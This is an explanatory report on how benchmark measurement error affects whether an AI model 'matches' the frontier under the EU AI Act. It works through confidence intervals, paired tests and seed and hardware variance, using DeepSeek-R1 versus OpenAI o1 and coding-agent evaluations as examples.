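# Statistical uncertainty in judging whether an AI model matches the frontier

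## The legal test and the statistics it needs

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Providers of these models have to document them, publish a summary of the training data and keep a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says these include evaluating the model with state-of-the-art tools, testing it adversarially, assessing and reducing EU-wide risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026.

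A model falls under the heavier duties mainly if it is as capable as the best existing models. Developers and regulators measure capability largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores have measurement error, because a model's score can change if it is asked different questions, run a second time or given reworded instructions. Anyone judging whether one model matches another therefore needs to know how much of the gap between their scores is noise.

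### Two routes to classification

The central legal term is "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ..." (text from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* page). Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities, so the whole systemic-risk regime depends on the comparison with the frontier.

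Article 51(1), in the version of 27 July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, contains two alternative conditions for classifying a model. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that it has capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those in point (a). The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts in office since June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission has to consider criteria listed in an annex, such as the size of the training data, the number of users and the model's autonomy. A model can therefore qualify under point (b) because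 of its reach, whatever its test scores. But when the Commission relies on capabilities, judging whether they are "equivalent" involves the same measurement problem as judging whether they "match".

In practice, most models are classified by their training compute. Under Article 51(2), a model counts as having high-impact capabilities, unless its provider successfully argues otherwise, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer). The lawmakers explain their reasoning in the Act's preamble, where artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total. An advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model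 to test. The recital also calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with benchmarks, and Article 51(3) directs the Commission to do both, when necessary, through delegated acts (a form of secondary legislation). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The July 2026 text still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. As more models that are far from the frontier cross it, more providers will have reason to argue that their models do not match the best, and they will need benchmark scores to do so.

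### What the definition leaves open

Article 3(64) does not specify a benchmark, a margin within which a lower score still counts as a match, or a confidence level that a regulator must reach before drawing a conclusion.

The European Commission does not take high-impact capabilities to mean "a fixed level of capabilities" and expects the level to change as models improve, according to paragraph 38 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). A Commission question-and-answer page similarly ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. When it assesses whether a model is among the most advanced, it will look at training compute and at "forecasted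 or achieved benchmark scores". The guidelines contain no rule for how close two scores have to be.

So a provider cannot look up a pass mark. Someone has to choose a reference model to compare the new model's score with, and choose again when the frontier moves. The plurals in the definition make this harder. "Models" could mean the best one or a leading group, and if it means a group, a new model might only have to match the weakest member. "Capabilities" could mean every skill, most skills or some average of them. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed to the Commission's research centre that evaluators combine several benchmarks into one score, but left the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority.

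None of these choices removes the noise, so even with one reference model and one agreed test, somebody still has to decide how to treat a four-point gap.

### What a benchmark score estimates

Suppose the test has 200 questions, each marked right or wrong. The reference model gets 152 right, or 76%. A new model, the candidate, gets 144 right, or 72%. Does the candidate match? (Both models are fictional. The arithmetic on them is the present author's and assumes that the questions are independent of one another.)

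The formulas come from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Miller treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a huge unseen pool of questions that the test's makers could equally well have asked. The 72% is an estimate of the share of the whole pool that the model would get right, and another 200 questions from the same pool would have given a somewhat different estimate.

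The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited testing would give. For right-or-wrong questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The candidate's standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, and the reference model's is about 3.0 points.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, which gives 65.8% to 78.2% for the candidate and 70.1% to 81.9% for the reference model. The "95%" means that if evaluators repeatedly drew fresh questions and built an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. They cannot tell whether any particular interval does.

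Question-sampling variance (the uncertainty that comes from having only some of the possible questions) matters because Article 3(64) is about capabilities, which extend beyond the benchmark's 200 questions. It would be irrelevant if the law required a model only to score at least as high as the reference on those 200. People write benchmark questions rather than drawing them at random from a pool, and the list then stays fixed. If anything, treating the questions as a random sample from a pool understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out the possibility that the test is a poor sample of the skill.

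Evaluators can also easily overcount the questions by treating related ones as independent. MGSM, a multilingual test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems translated into ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, once he allowed for the grouping. An evaluator who ignores the grouping can report differences between models that the data do not support.

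### Comparing two models in pairs

The two intervals above overlap heavily, but comparing them by eye ignores the fact that both models answered the same 200 questions. If those questions were unusually hard, both scores would be too low, and this shared error has no bearing on which model is better.

A paired comparison takes this out. The evaluator goes through the test question by question, subtracts the reference model's result from the candidate's, and computes the standard error of those differences. In symbols, the variance (the square of the standard error) of the difference between models A and B is

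Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Treating the two scores as unrelated means leaving out the last term. In Miller's worked example, with a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores, pairing cuts the variance by a third, at no cost in extra testing.

For the fictional models, the unpaired calculation puts the difference at −4 points with a standard error of 4.4, so the 95% interval runs from 12.6 points behind to 4.6 ahead. What the paired calculation gives depends on which questions each model got right. Here are two patterns, both consistent with total scores of 144 and 152:

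| Pattern | Both right | Only candidate right | Only reference right | Both wrong | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 132 | 12 | 20 | 36 | −9.5 to +1.5 points |
| B | 142 | 2 | 10 | 46 | −7.4 to −0.6 points |

In pattern A the models disagree on 32 questions, so an 8-question advantage could easily be luck. In pattern B they disagree on only 12, and the reference model wins 10 of those. The confidence interval for the difference then excludes zero, so the data show a difference. Because the totals and each model's separate confidence interval are the same in both patterns, an evaluator who has only the headline percentages cannot tell A from B. This is a good reason for a regulator to ask providers for question-level results.

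### Questions, runs and prompts

The 200 questions are one source of noise. Another is run-to-run variance. A model that takes the same test twice under the same instructions will usually get different scores, because language models normally choose each word partly at random. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review post published through the machine-learning conference ICLR, also attributes this variance to differences in hardware and randomness in the test environment. A third source is prompt sensitivity, which means that the score changes when the instructions are reworded or reformatted, even though the task stays the same.

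Miller's framework covers questions and runs. Suppose an evaluator puts each of n questions to the model K times and averages everything. Then

Variance of the mean score = (between-question variance + within-question variance / K) / n

Each question has its own success rate for a given model, perhaps 95% for an easy one and 20% for a hard one. The between-question variance measures how widely these rates spread across the pool, and the within-question variance measures how much individual answers to a question vary around that question's rate. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

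Increasing K, the number of runs, reduces the run-to-run noise but not the error from having a limited number of questions, while adding questions reduces both. Miller works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-question variance is 1/12 and the average within-question variance is 1/6. With those values, the formula gives a 200-question test a standard error of 3.5 percentage points for one run, 2.5 for four runs and 2.2 for ten (the present author's calculation). With unlimited runs it would still be 2.0. Asking 800 different questions once each requires the same number of answers as four runs of the 200-question test, but lowers the standard error to 1.8.

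The evaluator cannot separate the two terms with a single run. The 3.2 points computed for the candidate above combine both, which is fine for an interval on the score but does not help the evaluator decide whether to add runs or questions.

Miller advises against reducing run-to-run noise by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, although the noise largely disappears at temperature zero. In one of his examples, a true-or-false test, a question the model would have answered correctly 60% of the time is now answered correctly every time, while one it would have answered correctly 40% of the time is always missed. Every success rate becomes 0 or 1, and the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single run at the normal setting (1/12 between questions plus 1/6 from run-to-run noise), so the evaluator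 has gained no precision and can no longer gain any by repeating the test. Lowering the temperature may also change how well the model performs, in which case the evaluator is no longer measuring its performance at the normal setting.

The formula does not account for prompt effects, because all n × K answers come from the same set of instructions. If a particular answer format lowers the candidate's score by two points, it does so in every run, and averaging over more runs or more questions will not reveal it. More data only narrows the interval around the score the model gets with that prompt.

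To account for prompt wording, an evaluator would have to test several wordings and add a third term, the variance between wordings divided by the number tried. Suppose, for illustration, that rewording typically moves a whole-test score by two points, independently of the other noise. With one prompt, ten runs and Miller's variances, the standard error on 200 questions rises from 2.2 to 3.0 points. With ten times as many questions it would fall only to 2.1, compared with 0.7 under the formula without the prompt term (again the present author's calculation). Pairing does not reliably remove this error, because it cancels a prompt effect only if the effect is the same for both models, and a wording that suits one model may lower the other's score.

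### Why finding no difference does not show equality

In pattern A, the paired interval runs from −9.5 to +1.5 points. It includes zero, so the models are statistically indistinguishable on this test. This does not show that the candidate performs as well as the reference model, because the data are compatible with the candidate being slightly better or much worse, including nine points worse.

Suppose the candidate scores 72% and the reference model 76%, and the proportions in pattern A stay fixed while the length of the test changes. On 50 questions, the interval runs from about 15 points behind to 7 ahead. On 2,000 questions, it runs from 5.7 to 2.3 points behind, which shows a clear difference. If "no difference found" counted as a match, the candidate would match on the short tests and fail on the long one, so poor testing would be the surest way to produce a match.

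This matters in practice because short tests are common. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and one run each, a true gap must be at least 13.2 points for evaluators to detect it 80% of the time. Many models will look "indistinguishable from the frontier" on a test like that.

To show that two models are close, an evaluator has to rule out large gaps, which requires someone to set the largest acceptable gap.

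### Three readings of "match"

The wording of Article 3(64) leaves room for at least three rules, and they give different answers for the same pair of models.

On the **point-estimate** reading, a model matches if its score is at least as high as the reference model's. A candidate with 72% does not match a reference with 76%. The word "recorded" in the definition gives this reading some support, since a recorded score is a plain number. The test is simple and anyone can check it, but it treats a gap of half a point the same as a gap of twenty, and when two models are equally capable, the result is close to a coin toss. Miller's fictional example shows how scores alone can mislead across several benchmarks. "Galleon" leads "Dreadnought" by 2.5 points on one benchmark and trails it by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two others. Dreadnought is better by number of wins, but Miller's paired intervals show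 that only Galleon's lead is statistically significant.

The **overlapping-intervals** reading counts a model as a match if its confidence interval overlaps the reference model's. The intervals here are 65.8–78.2% and 70.1–81.9%, so the candidate matches. This reading takes account of uncertainty in the scores, but it has both of the defects described above. It ignores the pairing, so the candidate counts as a match in pattern B even though the data show that it is worse. It also makes a match more likely on a shorter test, because a shorter test has wider intervals. Under the AI Act, a match brings legal duties, so a noisy test would pull weaker models into the systemic-risk class. A provider who wanted to stay out of that class would have a reason to pay for more questions, while one who wanted to advertise parity with the frontier would have a reason to use fewer.

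On the **defined-margin** reading, the regulator first sets a parity margin, a difference small enough to count as a match. Because the legal phrase is "match or exceed", only a shortfall counts against the candidate, so the suitable tool is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any shortfall from the reference is smaller than the margin. In its simplest form, the candidate passes if the lower end of the paired 95% interval is above minus the margin. In pattern A the lower end is −9.5, so the candidate has been shown to match if the margin is ten points, but not if it is five.

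It has not been shown to fall short by more than five points either, because the interval extends up to +1.5. A defined margin therefore allows a third result, "cannot tell", which the other two readings do not show. How such a model is treated depends on who has to prove what, and the European Commission requires a provider that contests the compute presumption to produce the evidence. The margin reading can also accept a model that is demonstrably worse. In pattern B, the candidate counts as a match under an eight-point margin even though the data show that it trails. A regulator who objects to this can choose a smaller margin, which requires a longer test. Statistical methods can determine how many questions a given margin requires, but setting the margin takes a judgement about how much worse a model can be and still carry the risks that the Act is meant to address.

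Any reading that tolerates a gap also needs a firm rule for choosing the reference model. The guidelines treat having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'". On a literal reading, a candidate that matches at 72% joins that group and could serve as the reference for the next model, which matches it at 68%, and so on. Each step is within the tolerance, but after five steps the "frontier" is at 56%. Comparing every candidate with the top model, and never with one that qualified only because of the tolerance, prevents this.

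## DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI o1: a parity claim on small tests

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called R1. DeepSeek (2025) announced that it had "performance on par with OpenAI-o1", and repeated the claim for "math, code, and reasoning tasks". OpenAI's o1 was then a leading "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. VentureBeat quoted similar wording from the accompanying paper, which referred to a specific version of o1, o1-1217. Newer models have long since overtaken both R1 and o1, but the claim is still a useful test case because "on par with" a leading model is close to what Article 3(64) means by "match", and DeepSeek published scores to support it.

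The scores below come from the revised version of DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The last two columns, calculated for this report with the standard-error formula for right-or-wrong questions, show the 95% margin for the gap between the models. The first margin is unpaired, and the second is paired, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results on the same questions. A gap larger than its margin is statistically distinguishable from zero.

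| Test | Questions | R1 (%) | o1 (%) | Gap | Margin, unpaired | Margin, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 79.8 | 79.2 | +0.6 | ±20.4 | ±14.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 71.5 | 75.7 | −4.2 | ±8.7 | ±6.1 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 225 | 53.3 | 61.7 | −8.4 | ±9.1 | ±6.4 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 97.3 | 96.4 | +0.9 | ±2.2 | ±1.5 |
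| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 49.2 | 48.9 | +0.3 | ±6.2 | ±4.4 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | about 4,300 | 30.1 | 47.0 | −16.9 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 |
| DROP (reading) | about 9,600 | 92.2 | 90.2 | +2.0 | ±0.8 | ±0.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | about 14,000 | 90.8 | 91.8 | −1.0 | ±0.7 | ±0.5 |

DeepSeek also compared the models on two sets of programming-contest problems. R1 was ahead on LiveCodeBench (65.9% against 63.4%) and slightly behind on Codeforces (a rating of 2029 against 2061). The table leaves these out because the size of LiveCodeBench depends on the dates chosen, and a Codeforces rating is not a share of correct answers.

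Only the unpaired margins apply to what DeepSeek published. The company had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from official reports and could not compare the two models' answers question by question. OpenAI may also have used different prompts and settings, and neither column accounts for that difference.

### Thirty problems

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a high-school competition with two 15-problem papers each year. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, so R1's lead of 0.6 points is less than a fifth of one problem. DeepSeek could report such a small fraction because it had R1 answer every problem 64 times, for a total of 1,920 answers, and averaged the results. The lead corresponds to about 12 of those answers.

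For a single run, the standard error of R1's score would be √(0.798 × 0.202 / 30), or 7.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±14 points. (This and the other calculations on AIME are the present author's and treat the 30 problems as independent draws from a larger pool.) That interval includes run-to-run noise, nearly all of which DeepSeek removed by averaging over runs. How much of the ±14 points remains depends on how much R1's success rate varies between problems.

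If R1 solved some problems every time and the others never, there was no run-to-run noise to remove, and the interval stays at ±14. To calculate the other extreme, we can use the share of problems that R1 solved at least once in 64 attempts, which was 90% (27 of 30) according to DeepSeek's paper. The other three have a success rate of zero, as far as 64 attempts can show, so the 27 must average 88.7% to produce the overall score of 79.8%. The rates vary least if all 27 are equal. The between-question variance is then 0.9 × 0.887² − 0.798², or 0.071, and the within-question variance is the remaining 0.090.

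With these values, the standard error is 7.3 points for one answer per problem, 5.6 for four and 4.9 for 64. With unlimited answers it would still be 4.9, so question sampling alone leaves an interval of ±9.5 points. DeepSeek measured R1's score on these 30 problems very precisely, but that score is a much less precise guide to how R1 would do on another 30.

DeepSeek also tested R1 on newer problems, to check that it had not memorised the old ones. On a 15-problem paper from AIME 2025, R1 scored 75% and o1 80%, a gap of 0.7 of a problem. This reversed their order on the 2024 problems, so an evaluator using the point-estimate reading would have concluded that R1 matched o1 on the 2024 problems and fell short on the 2025 paper. With so few problems, a reversal like this is unsurprising even if neither model is better.

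### What the larger tests could resolve

MATH-500 has almost 17 times as many questions, and its margins of error are much smaller, partly because both models answer nearly everything correctly. R1's lead of 0.9 points is four or five questions. The unpaired interval for the gap runs from 1.3 points behind to 3.1 ahead, and with a correlation of 0.5 it would run from 0.6 behind to 2.4 ahead. The gap would be significant only if the correlation were above about 0.84. The 0.3-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is one or two tasks out of 500, far too small to distinguish from chance.

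R1 trails o1 most clearly on SimpleQA, where the deficit is 17 points and the margin of error is two, so o1 was better at recalling facts. The one-point deficit on MMLU is also larger than its margin, provided both companies used the full test. The 8.4-point deficit on Aider-Polyglot falls just inside the margin for an unpaired comparison, but it would exceed the margin for a paired one if the correlation between the two models' scores on each problem were above roughly 0.15.

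GPQA Diamond is harder to judge. DeepSeek's paper marks o1's 75.7% as statistically significant, using a t-test at the 1% level, although the gap of 4.2 points is well inside both margins in the table. Those margins may be somewhat too wide, since DeepSeek averaged 64 answers per question and the formula assumes one. But the t-test probably also left out some of the uncertainty, because the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), marks some very small leads as significant when it compares R1 with earlier stages of its own training. These include 79.8% against 78.1% on AIME 2024, a difference of about half a problem, and 82.5% against 82.3% on FRAMES, a test of answering questions from long documents.

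Such small gaps would probably not be statistically significant in a test that accounted for the choice of questions. The t-test probably measured only how much repeated answers vary on a fixed set of questions. That is a legitimate thing to measure, but a regulator who read "significant" as a statement about capability would be misled.

### How many questions it would take

Miller's guide to test statistics offers three tools for a comparison like this one: clustered standard errors, paired differences and power analysis.

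Clustered standard errors matter for DROP, where R1's two-point lead appears to be well outside the margin. The table treats the questions as independent, but DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller corrects for this with

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j that share a passage. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In the extreme case where all questions on a passage stand or fall together, each passage counts as a single observation. The correction that roughly tripled the standard error on DROP can also be small: on RACE-H, another reading test, Miller found an increase only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

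If the same tripling applies to R1 and o1, the unpaired margin on DROP grows from ±0.8 to ±2.4 points, which is larger than R1's lead. Pairing at a correlation of 0.5 would narrow the margin to ±1.7, and the lead would again exceed it (the present author's calculation). So whether R1 beat o1 on this test of nearly 10,000 questions depends on information that DeepSeek did not have.

A company would not have to publish its raw answers to allow a paired comparison. Miller gives a version of the paired formula that needs only three numbers:

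SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

He recommends that companies report the correlation whenever they compare models. Calculating it requires running both models on the same questions, but DeepSeek could not easily run o1.

The third tool, power analysis, tells an evaluator before testing how many questions are needed. The evaluator chooses the gap δ that the test should detect, an acceptable rate of false alarms α (usually 5%) and an acceptable rate of misses β (often 20%). The required number of questions is

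n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The z terms come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual choices of significance level and power. The term ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' success rates, σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' within-question variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. Because δ is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions.

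In Miller's example, the evaluator wants to detect a three-point gap, there is no run-to-run noise, and ω² is 1/9. The formula gives 969 questions, so he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. He derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5, which appears to be a mistake. Each model's success rates have a variance of 1/12 in his example, so his formula gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. A value of 1/9 would need a correlation of one third. With ω² at 1/12, the test needs about 730 questions. Pairing at a correlation of 0.5 also halves the variance of the difference, rather than reducing it by a third as he states, but his general advice still holds.

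In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, a figure calculated for this report from Miller's values.

For AIME, suppose that R1 and o1 have equal between-question variances within the range worked out above (0.071 to 0.161), a correlation of 0.5 and negligible run-to-run noise. With 30 problems, even a paired comparison could reliably detect only gaps larger than about 14 to 21 points, depending on the variance. If R1 were ten points worse than o1, the test would miss it roughly half to three quarters of the time. Detecting a true gap of 0.6 points would take between 15,000 and 35,000 problems, and AIME adds only 30 a year.

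### When the normal approximation fails

All the margins so far assume that an average score follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The central limit theorem guarantees that this is approximately true when a test has many independent questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that many language-model tests are too short for the approximation, and that using it usually makes error bars too small.

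They tested this on simulated data, where they knew the model's true accuracy. They drew 100 values for that accuracy, anywhere from 0 to 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this whole procedure of 80,000 tests five times. For every test they built intervals by several methods and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time.

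It did badly on shorter tests, and so did the more refined methods that Miller recommends. For grouped questions, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave correct coverage on small tests. In paired comparisons, all the non-Bayesian methods tested fell well short of correct coverage. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test's own results to see how much the average moves, did not fix the problem either.

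The approximation fails most visibly when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 15 problems on an AIME paper correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if it were certain that the model would never make a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals like this, and others that extended past 100%, when they applied the formula to published AIME 2025 results.

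For a single model's score, they recommend either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval as a replacement. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that accuracy rather than from the observed score. For 15 out of 15, it runs from about 80% to 100% (the present author's calculation). The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results. After S correct answers out of N, the accuracy has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the evaluator reports its middle 95%. For paired or grouped questions, they recommend Bayesian models that include the pairing or grouping.

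Bayesian methods can also give the probability that one model is better than another, which may be more useful to a regulator than an interval. On AIME 2024, treating each model's score as a single run and ignoring the pairing, the probability that R1 is better than o1 comes to about 52%. The probability that R1 is more than five points worse is about 30%. (Both are the present author's approximations.)

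The result of a Bayesian method depends on its starting assumption, and a provider could dispute the one a regulator chose. Bowyer and colleagues chose a neutral one. When they simulated models whose accuracy did not fit it, their intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation. They accept that the normal approximation works on long tests, and they do not claim an exact number of questions below which it always fails. They argue that evaluators lose nothing by switching, because the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse on long tests.

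Switching to the Wilson interval makes little difference for R1's AIME score. If R1 had solved 24 of the 30 problems in a single run, the normal interval would be 65.7% to 94.3% and the Wilson interval 62.7% to 90.5%. The Wilson interval is a few points lower but nearly as wide, so the gap of 0.6 points is still far too small to resolve. The choice of interval matters more when scores are close to 100%, which is now common on small mathematics tests. If a model solved 29 of 30 problems, the normal interval would run from 90% to 103%, which exceeds the maximum possible score, while the Wilson interval would run from 83% to about 99% (the present author's calculation).

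### What "on par" amounted to

DeepSeek's strongest evidence for parity in mathematics was MATH-500, although the two models' scores were closer on AIME. If the two companies tested under comparable conditions, the unpaired interval on MATH-500 rules out a deficit of more than 1.3 points for R1, so R1 would pass a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin. But both models scored above 96%, so MATH-500 could not show much difference between them even if one were far better at harder problems. AIME had harder problems, but so few that its unpaired interval includes a deficit of almost 20 points for R1. R1 would pass on AIME only with a margin so wide that few people would call the result a match.

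The published scores show no detectable gap between R1 and o1 on GPQA Diamond or SWE-bench Verified, but R1 could still be about 13 points worse on the first and about 6 points worse on the second. R1 may well have been as good as o1 at mathematics, code and reasoning, but the table was also consistent with R1 being clearly behind on several of the tests.

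## The same model run twice: mathematics and coding-agent tests

DeepSeek had R1 answer each AIME problem 64 times because the model does not always give the same answer. Most of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Evaluators control the picks with a "seed", a starting number for the random-number generator, so repeating the test with a new seed can produce different answers.

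Scores still change from run to run when the temperature is set to zero, even though the software then always picks the most probable token, which should remove the variation.

### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by an AI company, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. An evaluator who sends the same question twice cannot control how busy the server is, so the model's probabilities may differ slightly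 the second time.

A tiny difference can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" was about six percentage points more probable than "have" in one run, but "have" led by a hundredth of a point in another. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on the word it picked.

To measure the effect on scores, they ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from R1, the AIME 2024 score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three problems out of 30. This is about the most that 30 independent problems can produce, since the standard deviation would be √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, if every problem were a coin toss (the present author's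 calculation). A model of similar size without reasoning training varied by only 1.7 points. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so small errors can build up further, and their two most probable tokens often have nearly equal probabilities.

Switching the calculations from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers eliminated the reasoning model's variation on AIME and cut it on MATH-500 from 1.0 points to 0.1. Evaluators can make this switch if they run the model on their own machines, though the model will then run more slowly and use more memory. They usually can't choose the precision when they test a model through its provider's servers.

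The two groups disagree on part of the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues point to parallel calculations that finish in varying order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that changing load is the main cause, and that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns the same output. The experiment deliberately varied batch size and hardware, so its results fit both accounts.

### Small mathematics tests

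At normal temperatures, random sampling adds to these rounding effects. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, with a different seed every time, on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a 40-question mathematics competition. It reports a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because it exceeds both the coin-toss limit of 9.1 points for 30 problems and the largest standard deviation in the paper's table of AIME 2024 results, 8.9 points. Most values in that table are between 3 and 7 points, or one to two problems. The same models vary much less on MATH-500. The smallest model derived from R1 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on MATH-500.

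Noise on this scale had made some models appear to improve more than they had. Several teams had given this small model further training and reported large improvements, including gains of 10 to 15% for the Open-RS family of models. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model on AIME 2024, the original scored 28.7% and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of the three gains was statistically significant. One of the other retrained models, DeepScaleR, did improve, scoring 37.0%.

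They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points, ten runs reduce the run-to-run part of the standard error to 1.5 points, which is precise enough to show that the Open-RS claims don't hold up.

In the same study, models were run on five computing clusters with different hardware, and AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Hardware probably explains only part of this. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, as in most of the study, and the standard deviation of a run was about six points, the highest and lowest scores from five identical clusters would still typically differ by 4 or 5 points (this report's calculation).

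### Agents that take different paths

In a coding-agent test, the model works through a task in many steps, searching files, running commands, reading the output and deciding what to do next. The software around the model, called a "scaffold", passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. Each step depends on the ones before, so an early difference between two runs can change every later step.

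In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between repeated runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three openly available models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, one of which was zero, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. A gain of two or three points measured from a single run might therefore be due to chance.

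Setting the temperature to zero did not make scores more stable. With one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points at both temperatures. The lower temperature cut the average score by about a third without reducing its spread, which supports Miller's advice against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

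The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair at temperature zero, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. It then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, describes runs diverging over similar choices, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation.

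Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to increase the variation between runs, though they did not compare tasks of different lengths. A longer task can make the outcome of a single attempt harder to predict, but the effect on the overall score is limited because good and bad luck on different tasks tend to cancel out. With 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation of a single run's score is at most about 2.2 percentage points, which occurs when the model has a 50% chance of solving each task (this report's calculation).

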